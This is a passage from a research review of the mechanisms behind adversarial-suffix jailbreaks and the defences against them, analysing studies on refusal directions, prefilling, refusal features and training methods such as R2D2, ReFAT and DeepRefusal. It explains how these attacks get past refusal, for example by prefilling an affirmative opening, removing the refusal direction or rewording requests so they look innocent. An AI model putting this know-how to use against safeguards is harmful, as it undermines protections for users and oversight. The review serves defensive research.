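Safety training can bring the probability of a harmful response close to zero by lowering only the probability of its first token. The model then refuses reliably, but if anything gets it past that token, it is about as likely to continue the harmful response as it was before safety training.

Tests on base models, which have had no safety training, provide evidence about refusal that doesn't depend on suffixes. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 requests, but to only 2.1% when researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening lowered Gemma-7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model can already continue a refusal, so safety training only has to teach it to start one.

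Qi and colleagues then fed prewritten harmful answers to the safety-trained models and their base versions, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two at each token. The divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. They suggest two reasons. First, people who write example replies don't write refusals that begin with half a harmful answer. Second, preference optimization scores the model on its own replies, so once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely reaches the later tokens where a penalty would change its behavior.

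This account predicts that a suffix needs to do little more than produce the affirmative opening, and that suffixes should lose their effect on a model that can recover after starting a harmful answer. To create such a model, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They tested the model with GCG and with prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first tokens of the reply.

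| Attack | Original model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, the GCG paper's own requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

Prefilling lost more than 90% of its success, while GCG lost half on one set of requests and about 70% on the other. If suffixes worked only by producing an opening, they should have failed about as badly as prefilling, which supplies the opening directly. GCG's remaining success again suggests that some suffixes do more than produce an opening.

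The drop for GCG can't be attributed to depth alone, because in the other half of the training cases the model practised refusing from the first word, which might have helped against suffixes by itself. A third model trained only on those ordinary refusals would have separated the two effects.

Researchers still use this account. *ShallowDefend* (2026) calls current models' alignment shallow, though it relies on Qi and colleagues for that claim. Its method trains a model to assess the request before deciding how to answer. The effect of training then spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision, rather than concentrating in the first words of a refusal.

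### Several refusal directions

Neither account describes what happens inside the model. The internal account in earlier sections relied on a single refusal direction, but it did not explain why GCG suffixes got some Llama-2 models to answer more requests than removing that direction did.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found more than one direction that controls refusal. Arditi and colleagues had computed theirs by subtracting averages. Wollschläger and colleagues instead started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until removing it made the model answer harmful requests but left replies to harmless ones unchanged, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests.

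On models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing the optimized directions suppressed refusal about as well as removing the usual subtracted-average ones, with fewer side effects. Gemma-2-2B's score on a truthfulness test fell from 55.8 to 47.8 without the subtracted-average direction and to 51.4 without the optimized one. So the subtracted-average direction probably also carries information unrelated to refusal, which would affect measurements of how far a suffix moves the model along it.

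They then searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal, which they call cones. A cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at or above zero

where the vectors b are perpendicular to each other. They found cones with several dimensions in which every direction they sampled affected refusal.

Perpendicular directions can still interact, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, in which intervening on one direction must leave the other undisturbed through the later layers as well, and found several directions that passed.

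Suppose a request produces an activation of 4 along one refusal direction and 3 along another. A suffix that reduces the 4 to zero looks completely successful if a researcher measures only the first direction, but the remaining 3 may be enough for the model to refuse. A second suffix could succeed by reducing both activations, and the researcher would see the change in the second direction only as movement perpendicular to the first. This could explain why Ball and colleagues found that larger perpendicular shifts were associated with more success when they considered the shift by itself.

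The same idea could explain the Llama-2 puzzle, but nobody has shown that it does. Wollschläger and colleagues didn't test the Llama-2 models or measure how suffixes affect their cones. Their method also shares a weakness with GCG, because gradient descent finds vectors that can control refusal, and a model may not use all of them when it refuses normally. The search wasn't fully independent of the earlier direction either, because the researchers generated the example answers and refusals it used by removing or adding that direction.

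### What a refusal depends on

Finding a direction that controls refusal doesn't show what information determines whether a model refuses. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked whether refusal depends on a model's general representation of right and wrong or only on a narrower signal that the request is harmful.

He built a set of "moral directions" from three collections of moral stories, fables and ethical judgments, by subtracting average activations on neutral text from those on moral text. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, and 42 matched pairs of requests that lead to opposite moral judgments. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request into the other along only a limited number of moral directions, and measured what share of the full effect this reproduced.

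| Number of moral directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the effect on moral judgment | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Share of the effect on refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Copying more directions kept improving the transfer of moral judgment, but refusal levelled off after three. Copying a single direction for harm gave 0.33 for refusal. In this model, refusal seems to depend on a harm signal and not on most of the model's information about the morality of the request.

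The evidence for this contrast is thin. With 42 pairs, the confidence interval for one measure of the difference between judgment and refusal includes zero. OLMo is also an odd choice for studying refusal, since it refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in one test. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, moral directions carried 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, compared with 0.59 for harm alone. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive. Refusal apparently depends on different things in different models, so a suffix might have to interfere with different information in each, which would be another reason for transfer to be unreliable.

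This research and the suffix research both locate the refusal decision at the chat-template tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues' knockouts had already pointed there, though some agreement is unavoidable because the model computes its first word at those tokens. Reblitz-Richardson's new finding is that activations at the template token where he measured the decision varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in all four models he studied, compared with more than 33 at tokens within the text. This suggests that a suffix needs to change only a few quantities there, which may be why a 20-token string can have such a large effect.

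The two lines of research agree less on how many components are involved. In OLMo, the attention head that contributed most to the refusal decision accounted for 11.7% of the heads' combined effect, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. The feed-forward layers, which studies of attention leave out, supplied 38% of what was written at the decision token. Yin and colleagues broke refusal in Llama models with just eight heads, but they pushed those heads' outputs against refusal, which could cancel the contributions of many others.

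Researchers also disagree about where the refusal signal comes from. Arditi and colleagues found that their refusal direction already responds to harmful requests in base models. In OLMo, the base model's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the final model's, about twice that of a matched random comparison. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that safety training built the refusal signal largely from scratch. Perhaps the base model already has a signal for harm, and training adds a separate refusal signal at the template tokens that depends on the harm signal.

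### Whether a suffix hides the harm

If harm and refusal are separate signals, a suffix could either make the model treat the request as harmless or stop its recognition of harm from leading to a refusal.

In these models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the activations at the request's words or erase the information they hold. It can only affect how much of that information reaches later tokens. A paraphrased attack can change those activations because it rewords the request itself.

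Reblitz-Richardson reports that GPT-OSS-20B encodes harmfulness and refusal separately, which extends a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues. The harm direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction at a later token had a cosine similarity of only 0.16. The two directions were almost identical (0.98) when measured at the same token, but he had built that pair from largely overlapping sets of requests. Pushing Qwen2.5-14B along its harm direction reversed 33% of its judgments. A similar result on Llama-3.1-8B disappeared when he repeated the experiment with better controls, so the causal evidence comes from one model.

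In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for the same split. In each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they took the ten sparse autoencoder features closest to the refusal direction and estimated how much each affected the first word of the reply. They then kept the 20 features with the largest estimated effects across all layers. They repeated this for seven categories of harmful request. They call the features that appeared in every category refusal features. They call those that appeared in only some categories harm features, since these often concerned particular subjects such as drugs or violence.

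Forcing the harm features to negative values cut the activity of the refusal features by about half in both models, compared with 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama for random features. This supports the idea that the models refuse because they recognize harm. But because every candidate feature started close to the refusal direction, the study could easily have missed harm features that have little to do with refusal.

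When Yeo and colleagues then tested attacks, GCG failed on both models. This is surprising for Gemma-2-2B, where Ben-Tov and colleagues found many successful suffixes. Yeo and colleagues instead used readable suffixes from another method, which present the request as fiction or satire. These suffixes cut the activity of the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, most of the drop came at a single word about fiction. Also suppressing the harm features made little further difference, as one would expect if that word had already kept the harm features from triggering refusal.

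They measured both sets of features on harmful requests that a language model had rewritten to look innocent, and compared them with openly harmful versions of the same requests. These are the reductions caused by the innocent wording:

| Model and outcome | Refusal features | Harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, attack succeeded | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma, attack failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, attack succeeded | 40% | 10% |
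| Llama, attack failed | 10% | 5% |

In Llama, successful attacks mostly left the harm features unchanged. In Gemma, they weakened both the harm and refusal features, though most of that change occurred at the final template tokens, where information about harm may already be influencing whether the model refuses.

Another experiment, meant to test a detector, bears more directly on the question. The researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's full activations to separate openly harmful requests from harmless ones. It classified 97% of the successful rewritten requests to Llama and 48% of those to Gemma as harmful. A classifier that used only the refusal features classified most of them as harmless. So Llama's activations still marked the requests as harmful, while its refusal features resembled those for harmless requests. The full-activation classifier might label any strange prompt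 harmful, which could explain part of this result. Harmless requests rewritten in the same convoluted style would have been a good control.

A feature can also be weak because the input matches it less well or because something else in the model suppresses it. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) separates these causes for safety-related features by comparing requests that a model refused with rewritten versions that it answered. In three chat models, every feature that became less active was also more suppressed, except one that lost 14% of its activity. In Qwen3-1.7B, suppression of the most strongly affected feature quadrupled while its activity fell by 80%. This favours the view that the model still has the information needed to recognize harm, but something prevents that recognition from taking effect.

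These attacks all used readable text, so they are only indirect evidence about gibberish suffixes. The best evidence about those is still the structural argument and the detector from Yin and colleagues, which found signs of harm in requests that models had answered. Both suggest that a suffix stops the refusal more than it hides the harm.

### Suffixes and handwritten jailbreaks

If suffixes and handwritten jailbreaks cause the same internal change, we can learn something about refusal in general from findings about suffixes. Two studies give conflicting evidence on whether they do.

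In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery computed a steering vector for each type of jailbreak and tested whether it could stop the other types. When they applied the vector made from adversarial suffixes, 11 of 14 attack types never succeeded, and the most resistant type succeeded 15% of the time. Vectors made from a dozen other attacks, including role-play and poems, kept the success rate of adversarial suffixes to 10% or less.

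These steering results suggest that the attacks succeed through a common mechanism, but the same results could occur without one. Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even a question about yoga, so a vector that pushes strongly towards refusal would stop every type of attack, however each one worked.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, came to the opposite conclusion, that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attacks, and trained classifiers to predict from the last token's activation whether an attempt would succeed. On new attempts using attacks seen in training, the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time for three of five models and at least 70% for the other two. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training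 in turn and tested the classifiers on it. Average accuracy was mostly below 70% and often worse than guessing.

The classifiers could have failed on unfamiliar attacks even if all attacks work in the same way. Some attacks succeed much more often than others, so a classifier can score well by recognizing the attack and predicting its usual outcome, which it can't do for an attack it hasn't seen. When Kirch and colleagues used their classifiers to steer the models, the rate of harmful answers nearly doubled, so the classifiers had picked up something that affects compliance. But they may also have relied on recognizing the attack. A fairer test would train them to tell successes from failures within a single attack, then test them on another.

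The two conclusions are compatible if attacks work through different mechanisms that end in the same last step. Yeo and colleagues' results fit this explanation because readable suffixes and rewritten requests both weakened the refusal features, although only the rewriting changed the request. The finding that GCG suffixes dominate attention at the template tokens far more than handwritten jailbreaks do also fits. If so, suffixes are good evidence about the last step of refusal but poor evidence about how handwritten jailbreaks reach it.

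### Suffix search as a test of location

Most researchers find a suffix first and then look at its effects. A group of three Harvard researchers reversed this by using the search itself to test where refusal resides. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, replaced GCG's affirmative target with losses that measure the refusal direction at different places in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The two most important are

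single-site loss = (h · r̂)² at layer 14 and the last token

all-sites loss = average of (h · r̂)² over every layer and every token

where h is the activation and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. They reasoned that if refusal depends on one place, the single-site search should work best, and that if it is spread through the model, the all-sites search should.

Cakar and colleagues have published opposite conclusions about whether refusal is localized or distributed. According to the abstract of *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives* on the ICLR conference website, targeting a single site works better than targeting all sites, so refusal is localized. According to the abstract they published in an AAAI proceedings volume on 23 June 2026, targeting all sites works better, so refusal is distributed. The two abstracts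 are otherwise almost identical.

The ICLR abstract has no date, but it is very probably the earlier of the two. Its ranking matches a course paper from autumn 2025, Kehe, Cakar and Guan (2025), in *Improving GCG*, while its other results match the June version. The all-sites conclusion therefore appears to be the researchers' latest. These are the success rates from the course paper and the 2026 paper, by three judges:

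| Method | Phrases, 2025 | Llama Guard, 2025 | HarmBench, 2025 | Phrases, 2026 | Llama Guard, 2026 | HarmBench, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard GCG | 76% | 0% | 1% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Single site | 82% | 4% | 6% | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| All sites | 75% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direction removed | 98% | 50% | 56% | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The later conclusion depends on phrase matching, which counted 39% of replies as successes when there was no attack. The all-sites suffix also scored slightly higher on Llama Guard, but the single-site suffix still scored higher on HarmBench, by 4% to 1%. That is a difference of three replies if the test set had about 100 requests. The last row involves no suffix search, yet its HarmBench score changed by six points between the two versions, so differences of this size mean very little.

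The main change between the versions was the set of harmful requests used in the search, which the course paper took from Arditi and colleagues' data and the 2026 paper took from Zou and colleagues'. Each result comes from only one suffix per method, the one with the lowest loss. GCG's suffixes vary so much that a different random seed could easily have reversed the ranking again. None of the suffixes worked well. After 200 steps, standard GCG got almost no harmful answers from a model on which Zou and colleagues had reached 84%.

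*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* makes a similar comparison of losses, and the ranking depends on the model. A search aimed at activations beat standard GCG on Gemma-2-2B, by 27.3% to 13.6%, but lost on Qwen3-1.7B, by 40.9% to 50.0%. With only 22 requests, the difference is three replies on Gemma and two on Qwen.

A larger experiment would make the ranking more reliable, but it wouldn't show where refusal is located in the model, because how easily a search succeeds depends on the loss as well as the model. An average over many sites changes a little with almost every token swap, which gives the search more guidance than a single number does. Cakar and colleagues acknowledge in their results section that the all-sites loss may have done well because it provided a richer gradient.

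The losses also don't isolate the places they are named after. Each layer adds its output to the activation from the layer before, so a suffix that weakens refusal at layer 10 will usually weaken it at layer 14 too, whichever loss was used to find it. Conversely, a search can reduce the all-sites loss considerably without changing the value that matters, because the loss is an average over every layer and token. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, 40 tokens give 1,280 values. Many of these can't change because they belong to the request, which comes before the suffix. Others belong to the suffix's own tokens, where a low value may not affect the reply.

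The course paper includes one measurement of what the suffixes did inside the model, and it suggests that they didn't do what their losses were meant to achieve. The researchers compared the activations with a suffix to the activations with the refusal direction removed. The bare request was at a distance of about 360 from the second set. With the single-site suffix the distance was 390, and with the all-sites suffix it was 430, the same as for standard GCG. Whatever the suffixes did to the refusal direction, they also changed a great deal else. (The paper gives cosine similarities for the same comparison, but several are above 1, which is impossible.)

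Cakar and colleagues apply the same reasoning to model size. A faster version of their search scored 58% on Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, 34% with four billion and 0% with twelve billion, again by phrase matching. They suggest that larger models may spread refusal over more dimensions, but the larger models might equally have had better safety training or needed a longer search.

Interventions are a better test of location, because the researcher changes one place and observes the effect on the rest of the model. Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting the refusal direction at a single layer broke refusal about as well as removing it at every layer. Changing one layer is therefore enough to control refusal in those models, but refusal may be computed earlier, since the activation at any layer contains everything that earlier layers have added. To find out which of those additions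 matter, researchers have to block or replace them one at a time, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did with attention from the suffix.

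## Whether the diagnosis helps to repair models

If a suffix has exposed the real fault in a model's refusals, repairing that fault should stop newly optimized suffixes and other jailbreaks that exploit it, without making the model much worse at ordinary tasks. Many researchers instead test whether old suffixes still work on the altered model, which is easier. But GCG fits a suffix so closely to one model that a change unrelated to refusal could also stop the suffix from working.

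Two checks help to distinguish a change that repairs the cause of a failure from one that merely disturbs the model. An equally large but unrelated change should protect the model much less, and the protection should hold against a new search for adversarial prompts on the repaired model.

### Shrinking the strongest attention links

The repair by Ben-Tov and colleagues, hijacking suppression, weakens the strongest attention links from the user's text to the chat-template tokens. It doesn't require identifying which part of a message is the suffix, so it also alters how the model processes ordinary messages.

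The repair only slightly reduced the models' general performance. On a test of general helpfulness, a judge preferred the Gemma model's answers to an older model's 65.6% of the time before the repair and 63.4% after it. The Qwen and Llama models lost 1.0 and 1.6 points on the same test, and all three models lost a point or less on a multiple-choice knowledge test.

GCG's success rate fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%, but the 60% reflects how the researchers chose the prompts, not how often GCG defeats these models. For each model, they assembled 1,500 stored prompts, of which 60% had succeeded, 20% had failed and 20% were borderline. In another of their experiments, the average suffix worked on 11% of requests to Gemma, 35% to Qwen and 2% to Llama. The share of successful prompts that still worked is a more useful measure. It was about one in six on Gemma, one in four on Qwen and two in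 five on Llama, assuming no failed or borderline prompt became a success.

All the stored prompts came from searches on the unrepaired models. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not run GCG again on the repaired models, as a real attacker would. A new search might find suffixes that don't depend on the strongest links. The researchers had made suffixes more universal by rewarding attention to them, so GCG can evidently change how a suffix uses attention when the loss rewards it.

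The experiment also tested the repair only on GCG prompts. Handwritten jailbreaks dominate attention much less, so the repair may do little against them. The experiment's main addition to the earlier knockout is the practical finding that a mild version of the same cut stops most existing suffixes with little downside.

### Pushing the activation back

Scherbakov and colleagues tested a defence that has a control for fragility. They took the five concept directions along which suffixes had moved the activation most and pushed the activation back along each in turn. They intervened at one layer, about four fifths of the way through the model, and only at the last token of the prompt.

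The strongest push was half as long as the activation itself, and on both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B it reduced harm far more than random pushes of the same length. Weaker pushes separate the two effects better. These are the average harm scores for Qwen:

| Length of push relative to activation | Against the suffix's shift | Further along the shift | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.527 |
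| 0.10 | 0.439 | 0.561 | 0.512 |
| 0.25 | 0.215 | 0.586 | 0.482 |
| 0.50 | 0.079 | 0.549 | 0.377 |

When the pushes were a quarter of the activation's length, the targeted ones lowered the score by 0.312 and the random ones by 0.045. Pushing further along the suffix's shift made the replies slightly more harmful. Reversing the random pushes made little difference, as expected if they only disturb the attack.

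Qwen's suffixes were vulnerable mainly to large disturbances, and even those barely weakened Llama's. This is evidence against the idea that almost any change to the activations breaks a suffix, although changing them at every token might do more damage than changing them at one. The targeted pushes hardly affected harmless requests, so they did not just make the models refuse everything.

The defence lowered the score on Gemma-2-9B by only 10%, from 0.101 to 0.091, while the same method lowered it by 85% on Qwen. Few attacks on Gemma had succeeded, so there was little harm to remove, but the smaller percentage drop suggests that the directions a suffix moves in Gemma aren't what makes it comply. The experiment kept the same suffixes, so it doesn't show whether a new search would get around the defence.

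### Searching again through an autoencoder

Saiyed and colleagues did search again. They inserted a sparse autoencoder at one layer and ran GCG on the altered model, with gradients passing through the autoencoder. Across six models, median success was 19%, compared with 55% for GCG on the unaltered models. The results for individual models are less uniform:

| Model | Unaltered, its own suffixes | With autoencoder, old suffixes | With autoencoder, new suffixes | With autoencoder, no suffix |
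|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 53.2% | 7.1% | 23.9% | 8.3% |
| Gemma 9B | 77.3% | 9.2% | 38.1% | 1.8% |
| Gemma 27B | 74.8% | 38.5% | 41.5% | 33.5% |
| Llama 8B | 49.5% | 22.5% | 14.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama 70B | 43.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% | 10.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 9.6% | 16.1% | 16.1% |

On the two smaller Gemma models, the new search recovered a good part of the attack's lost success, so some of the apparent protection worked only against the old suffixes. On Mistral, the new suffixes did no better than the bare request, and on both Llama models they did worse. When a search doesn't beat the bare request, its low success rate is little evidence of how robust the model is.

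Other measurements also suggest that the autoencoder made the search harder. On Llama 8B, the loss was higher with the autoencoder (1.08, versus 0.82 without it), and the gradients at successive steps were much more alike, as if the search were repeating itself. Saiyed and colleagues attribute this to a bottleneck in which the autoencoder leaves the attack fewer directions to use.

They also tripled the number of search steps on 50 requests. Suffixes optimized through Llama's autoencoder then worked on 64% of requests to the unaltered Llama, up from 24%, so the search was far from finished after 500 steps. The researchers conclude that longer searches don't easily defeat the defence. But they cite figures for suffixes made on the unaltered models, which were not optimized against the autoencoder.

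The protection was stronger when the autoencoder used fewer features at a time. On Gemma 9B, old suffixes succeeded 0.9% of the time with about 11 active features, 14.4% with 68 and 21.2% with 310. Saiyed and colleagues present this as a dose–response relationship. But an autoencoder that uses fewer features usually reproduces the activation less accurately, so general damage would produce the same trend. Adding random noise as large as the reconstruction error would have been a good control.

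The success rate of old suffixes also depended on the autoencoder. At the same layer of Llama 8B, they succeeded 22.5% of the time with one autoencoder and between 0.5% and 2.3% of the time with others.

The defence was much less effective against other jailbreaks. On 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts, the average success rate fell from 23% to 16% according to the HarmBench classifier and from 45% to 41% according to the WildGuard classifier, but rose from 96% to 97% when measured by phrase matching. Saiyed and colleagues report no general benchmark scores, so it is unclear how much the defence impairs ordinary use.

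### Defences that mislead the attacker

A defence can also mislead an attack's measurements without fixing the underlying weakness. For example, an attacker who can edit a model's activations or weights can estimate the refusal direction and remove it. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes a defence that adds a false signal on harmful prompts, so that the attacker finds and removes the decoy instead. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of standard removal fell from 85% to 1.8%. But *Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes a different defence, notes that estimating the direction again on the defended model brings the success rate back up to 65%.

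*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports a related problem with latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to refuse while an algorithm changes its activations in whatever way most encourages a harmful answer. The training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal over more. The trained model was better at resisting attacks that used directions computed on other models but worse at resisting those computed on itself, so a test that used only directions from other models would have shown an improvement.

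### Training on suffixes

The most direct training method is to show the model suffixes and teach it to refuse, without any theory of why they work. *HarmBench* (2024), the benchmark that the classifier comes from, introduced a well-known version called R2D2. A single GCG suffix took about 20 minutes to produce, too long to make new ones at every training step. The researchers therefore kept a pool of 180 attacks and refined a few of them against the current model at each step. They trained on two losses:

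away loss = −log(1 − p(affirmative target))

toward loss = −log p(refusal)

One part of the training makes the compliant opening less likely, and the other makes a refusal more likely. The researchers trained the base version of Mistral 7B this way and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base. In PAIR and TAP, two of the attacks they used, another language model keeps rewriting the request until the target model answers it.

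| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 15.0% |
| GCG | 69.4% | 6.3% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 66.5% | 13.7% |
| AutoDAN (genetic algorithm) | 75.6% | 17.2% |
| PAIR | 59.1% | 47.8% |
| TAP | 67.8% | 61.9% |

R2D2 resisted new GCG searches run against the trained model, a test that has not yet been applied to hijacking suppression or steering. But it gave little protection against TAP. On requests with no extra context, TAP succeeded 78.6% of the time and GCG never did. R2D2 therefore seems to have taught the model to resist one kind of string without fixing whatever weakness TAP's rewritten requests exploit.

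Some of the other improvements may come from ordinary refusal training. Zephyr answered two thirds of the requests with no attack, so almost any training on refusals would have made it safer.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, based their defense on a diagnosis of how attacks work instead of on adversarial suffixes. They found that GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and handwritten jailbreaks all moved activations against the refusal direction. When they restored the activation along that direction to its usual level for harmful requests, the attacks mostly failed. On its own, this result is weak evidence that the attacks work by suppressing refusal along that direction, since a strong enough refusal signal might also stop an attack that worked in some other way.

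Their training method, ReFAT, tests the idea better. In some training passes on harmful requests, the researchers removed the refusal direction from the model's activations and trained it to refuse anyway. The direction changes as the model learns, so they recomputed it every four steps. After training, the model runs normally. These are the success rates on Mistral-7B, averaged over three judges:

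| Training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Handwritten | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41% | 64% | 70% | 77% | 73% | 86% |
| Refusals only | 14% | 58% | 43% | 50% | 15% | 70% |
| R2D2 | 6% | 23% | 40% | 27% | 19% | 45% |
| CAT | 10% | 20% | 46% | 32% | 10% | 67% |
| ReFAT | 6% | 17% | 22% | 29% | 7% | 21% |

The second row is a good control because it shows the results of training on the same data without removing the direction. GCG's success hardly changed there, so most of the protection against suffixes came from removing the direction, even though the training included no suffixes.

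But the GCG results don't show that the refusal direction is the cause. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which adds the noise to the input vectors that most encourages a harmful answer, isn't based on any account of how refusal works. Yet it did nearly as well as ReFAT against GCG on Mistral and slightly better on Llama-3-8B, where the attack success rate was 11.8% with CAT and 13.3% with ReFAT. ReFAT's advantage is clearest against PAIR, which succeeded less often against ReFAT than against CAT on all three models tested. This is better evidence that ReFAT corrected something the two kinds of attack share, because PAIR's rewritten requests look nothing like GCG's suffixes.

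ReFAT also took little compute, about 1.5 forward passes through the model per training step, compared with 2,566 for R2D2. Mistral's score on a knowledge test fell by less than one point. The model answered 88.4% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 92.4% but the same as with refusal training alone.

Some new GCG suffixes still worked, often by getting the model to reply in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues point out that such text is very different from the harmless instructions they used to compute the refusal direction, and suggest using more varied instructions.

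### Closing two routes at once

Several later methods build on the same idea. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) masks refusal features during training. DeepRefusal, introduced in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is the most informative successor for diagnosis. It removes a fixed refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. It also begins some training replies with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, much as Qi and colleagues did.

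Xie and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Llama-3-8B:

| Fine-tuning | GCG | Prefilling | Direction removed | Request hidden in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 62% | 82.7% | 83.5% | 58.8% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 50% | 3.0% | 77.7% | 46.7% |
| Refusals with the direction removed | 50% | 83.7% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Both | 2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Each part of the training almost eliminated the attack it imitates, but GCG still succeeded 50% of the time. Together they cut GCG's success rate to 2%. This is what we would expect if a suffix can succeed either by getting a harmful answer started or by weakening the refusal signal, since blocking one route leaves the other open. Training with the refusal direction removed was nearly enough to stop requests hidden in programming code, which suggests that these requests work mainly by weakening the refusal signal.

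The result has some weaknesses as a test of this explanation. GCG succeeded on only 24% of requests to the original model, so fine-tuning on refusals had made the model more vulnerable, and even the 50% figures are worse than that 24%. This fits Meade and colleagues' finding that plain fine-tuning gives weak protection against suffixes, but Yu and colleagues saw almost no increase in GCG's success rate when they trained the same model on refusals.

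Yu and colleagues also reduced GCG's success rate to 13% on that model without training on harmful openings. Xie and colleagues tried a version that recomputes the direction during training, as ReFAT does, and GCG succeeded 14% of the time against it. But removing the refusal direction from that version still worked on 76% of requests, compared with 10% in Yu and colleagues' tests. The details of the training evidently matter a lot, so the two-route pattern needs to be replicated on other models.

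DeepRefusal didn't protect against every attack. Requests hidden in code still worked 73.5% of the time on Mistral, and removing the refusal direction worked 36.9% of the time on Llama-2-7B. DeepRefusal also lowered Llama-3-8B's score on a conversation test from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10, while ordinary refusal training lowered it to 6.3. After DeepRefusal, Llama-3-8B refused 28.5% of harmless questions chosen to look harmful, and removing the direction at every opportunity during training raised this to 49.5%.

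### Which repairs confirm a cause

Lowering GCG's success rate isn't enough to show why the attack worked, because methods with very different targets can do it. In tests by Xie and colleagues, LAT cut GCG's success on Llama-3-8B to 2%, but the model still answered 91% of requests when its refusal direction was removed. CircuitBreaker, which disrupts the activations that accompany harmful answers, cut GCG's success to zero, but requests hidden in code still worked 46% of the time.

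The LAT result is compatible with the view that suffixes work by suppressing the refusal direction, since the training might make it harder for a prompt to do that. The model trained only with the direction removed is more of a problem for that view. It never complied when researchers removed the direction, but GCG attacks still succeeded half the time, so the suffixes must also have had some other effect.

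ReFAT comes closest to confirming a cause because it targets the supposed fault, has a control that used the same data, and held up against both new suffixes and rewritten requests. At least in open models with seven or eight billion parameters, it supports the claim that several kinds of jailbreak depend on weakening the refusal signal, but not the claim that suffixes have no other effect.

Steering supports the narrower conclusion that existing suffixes depend on the shifts it reverses, on Qwen and to a lesser extent on Llama. Autoencoder insertion doesn't meet the standard, because general damage to the activations could explain much of its effect. R2D2 doesn't meet it either, because a model can learn to resist suffixes while the weakness behind other jailbreaks remains.
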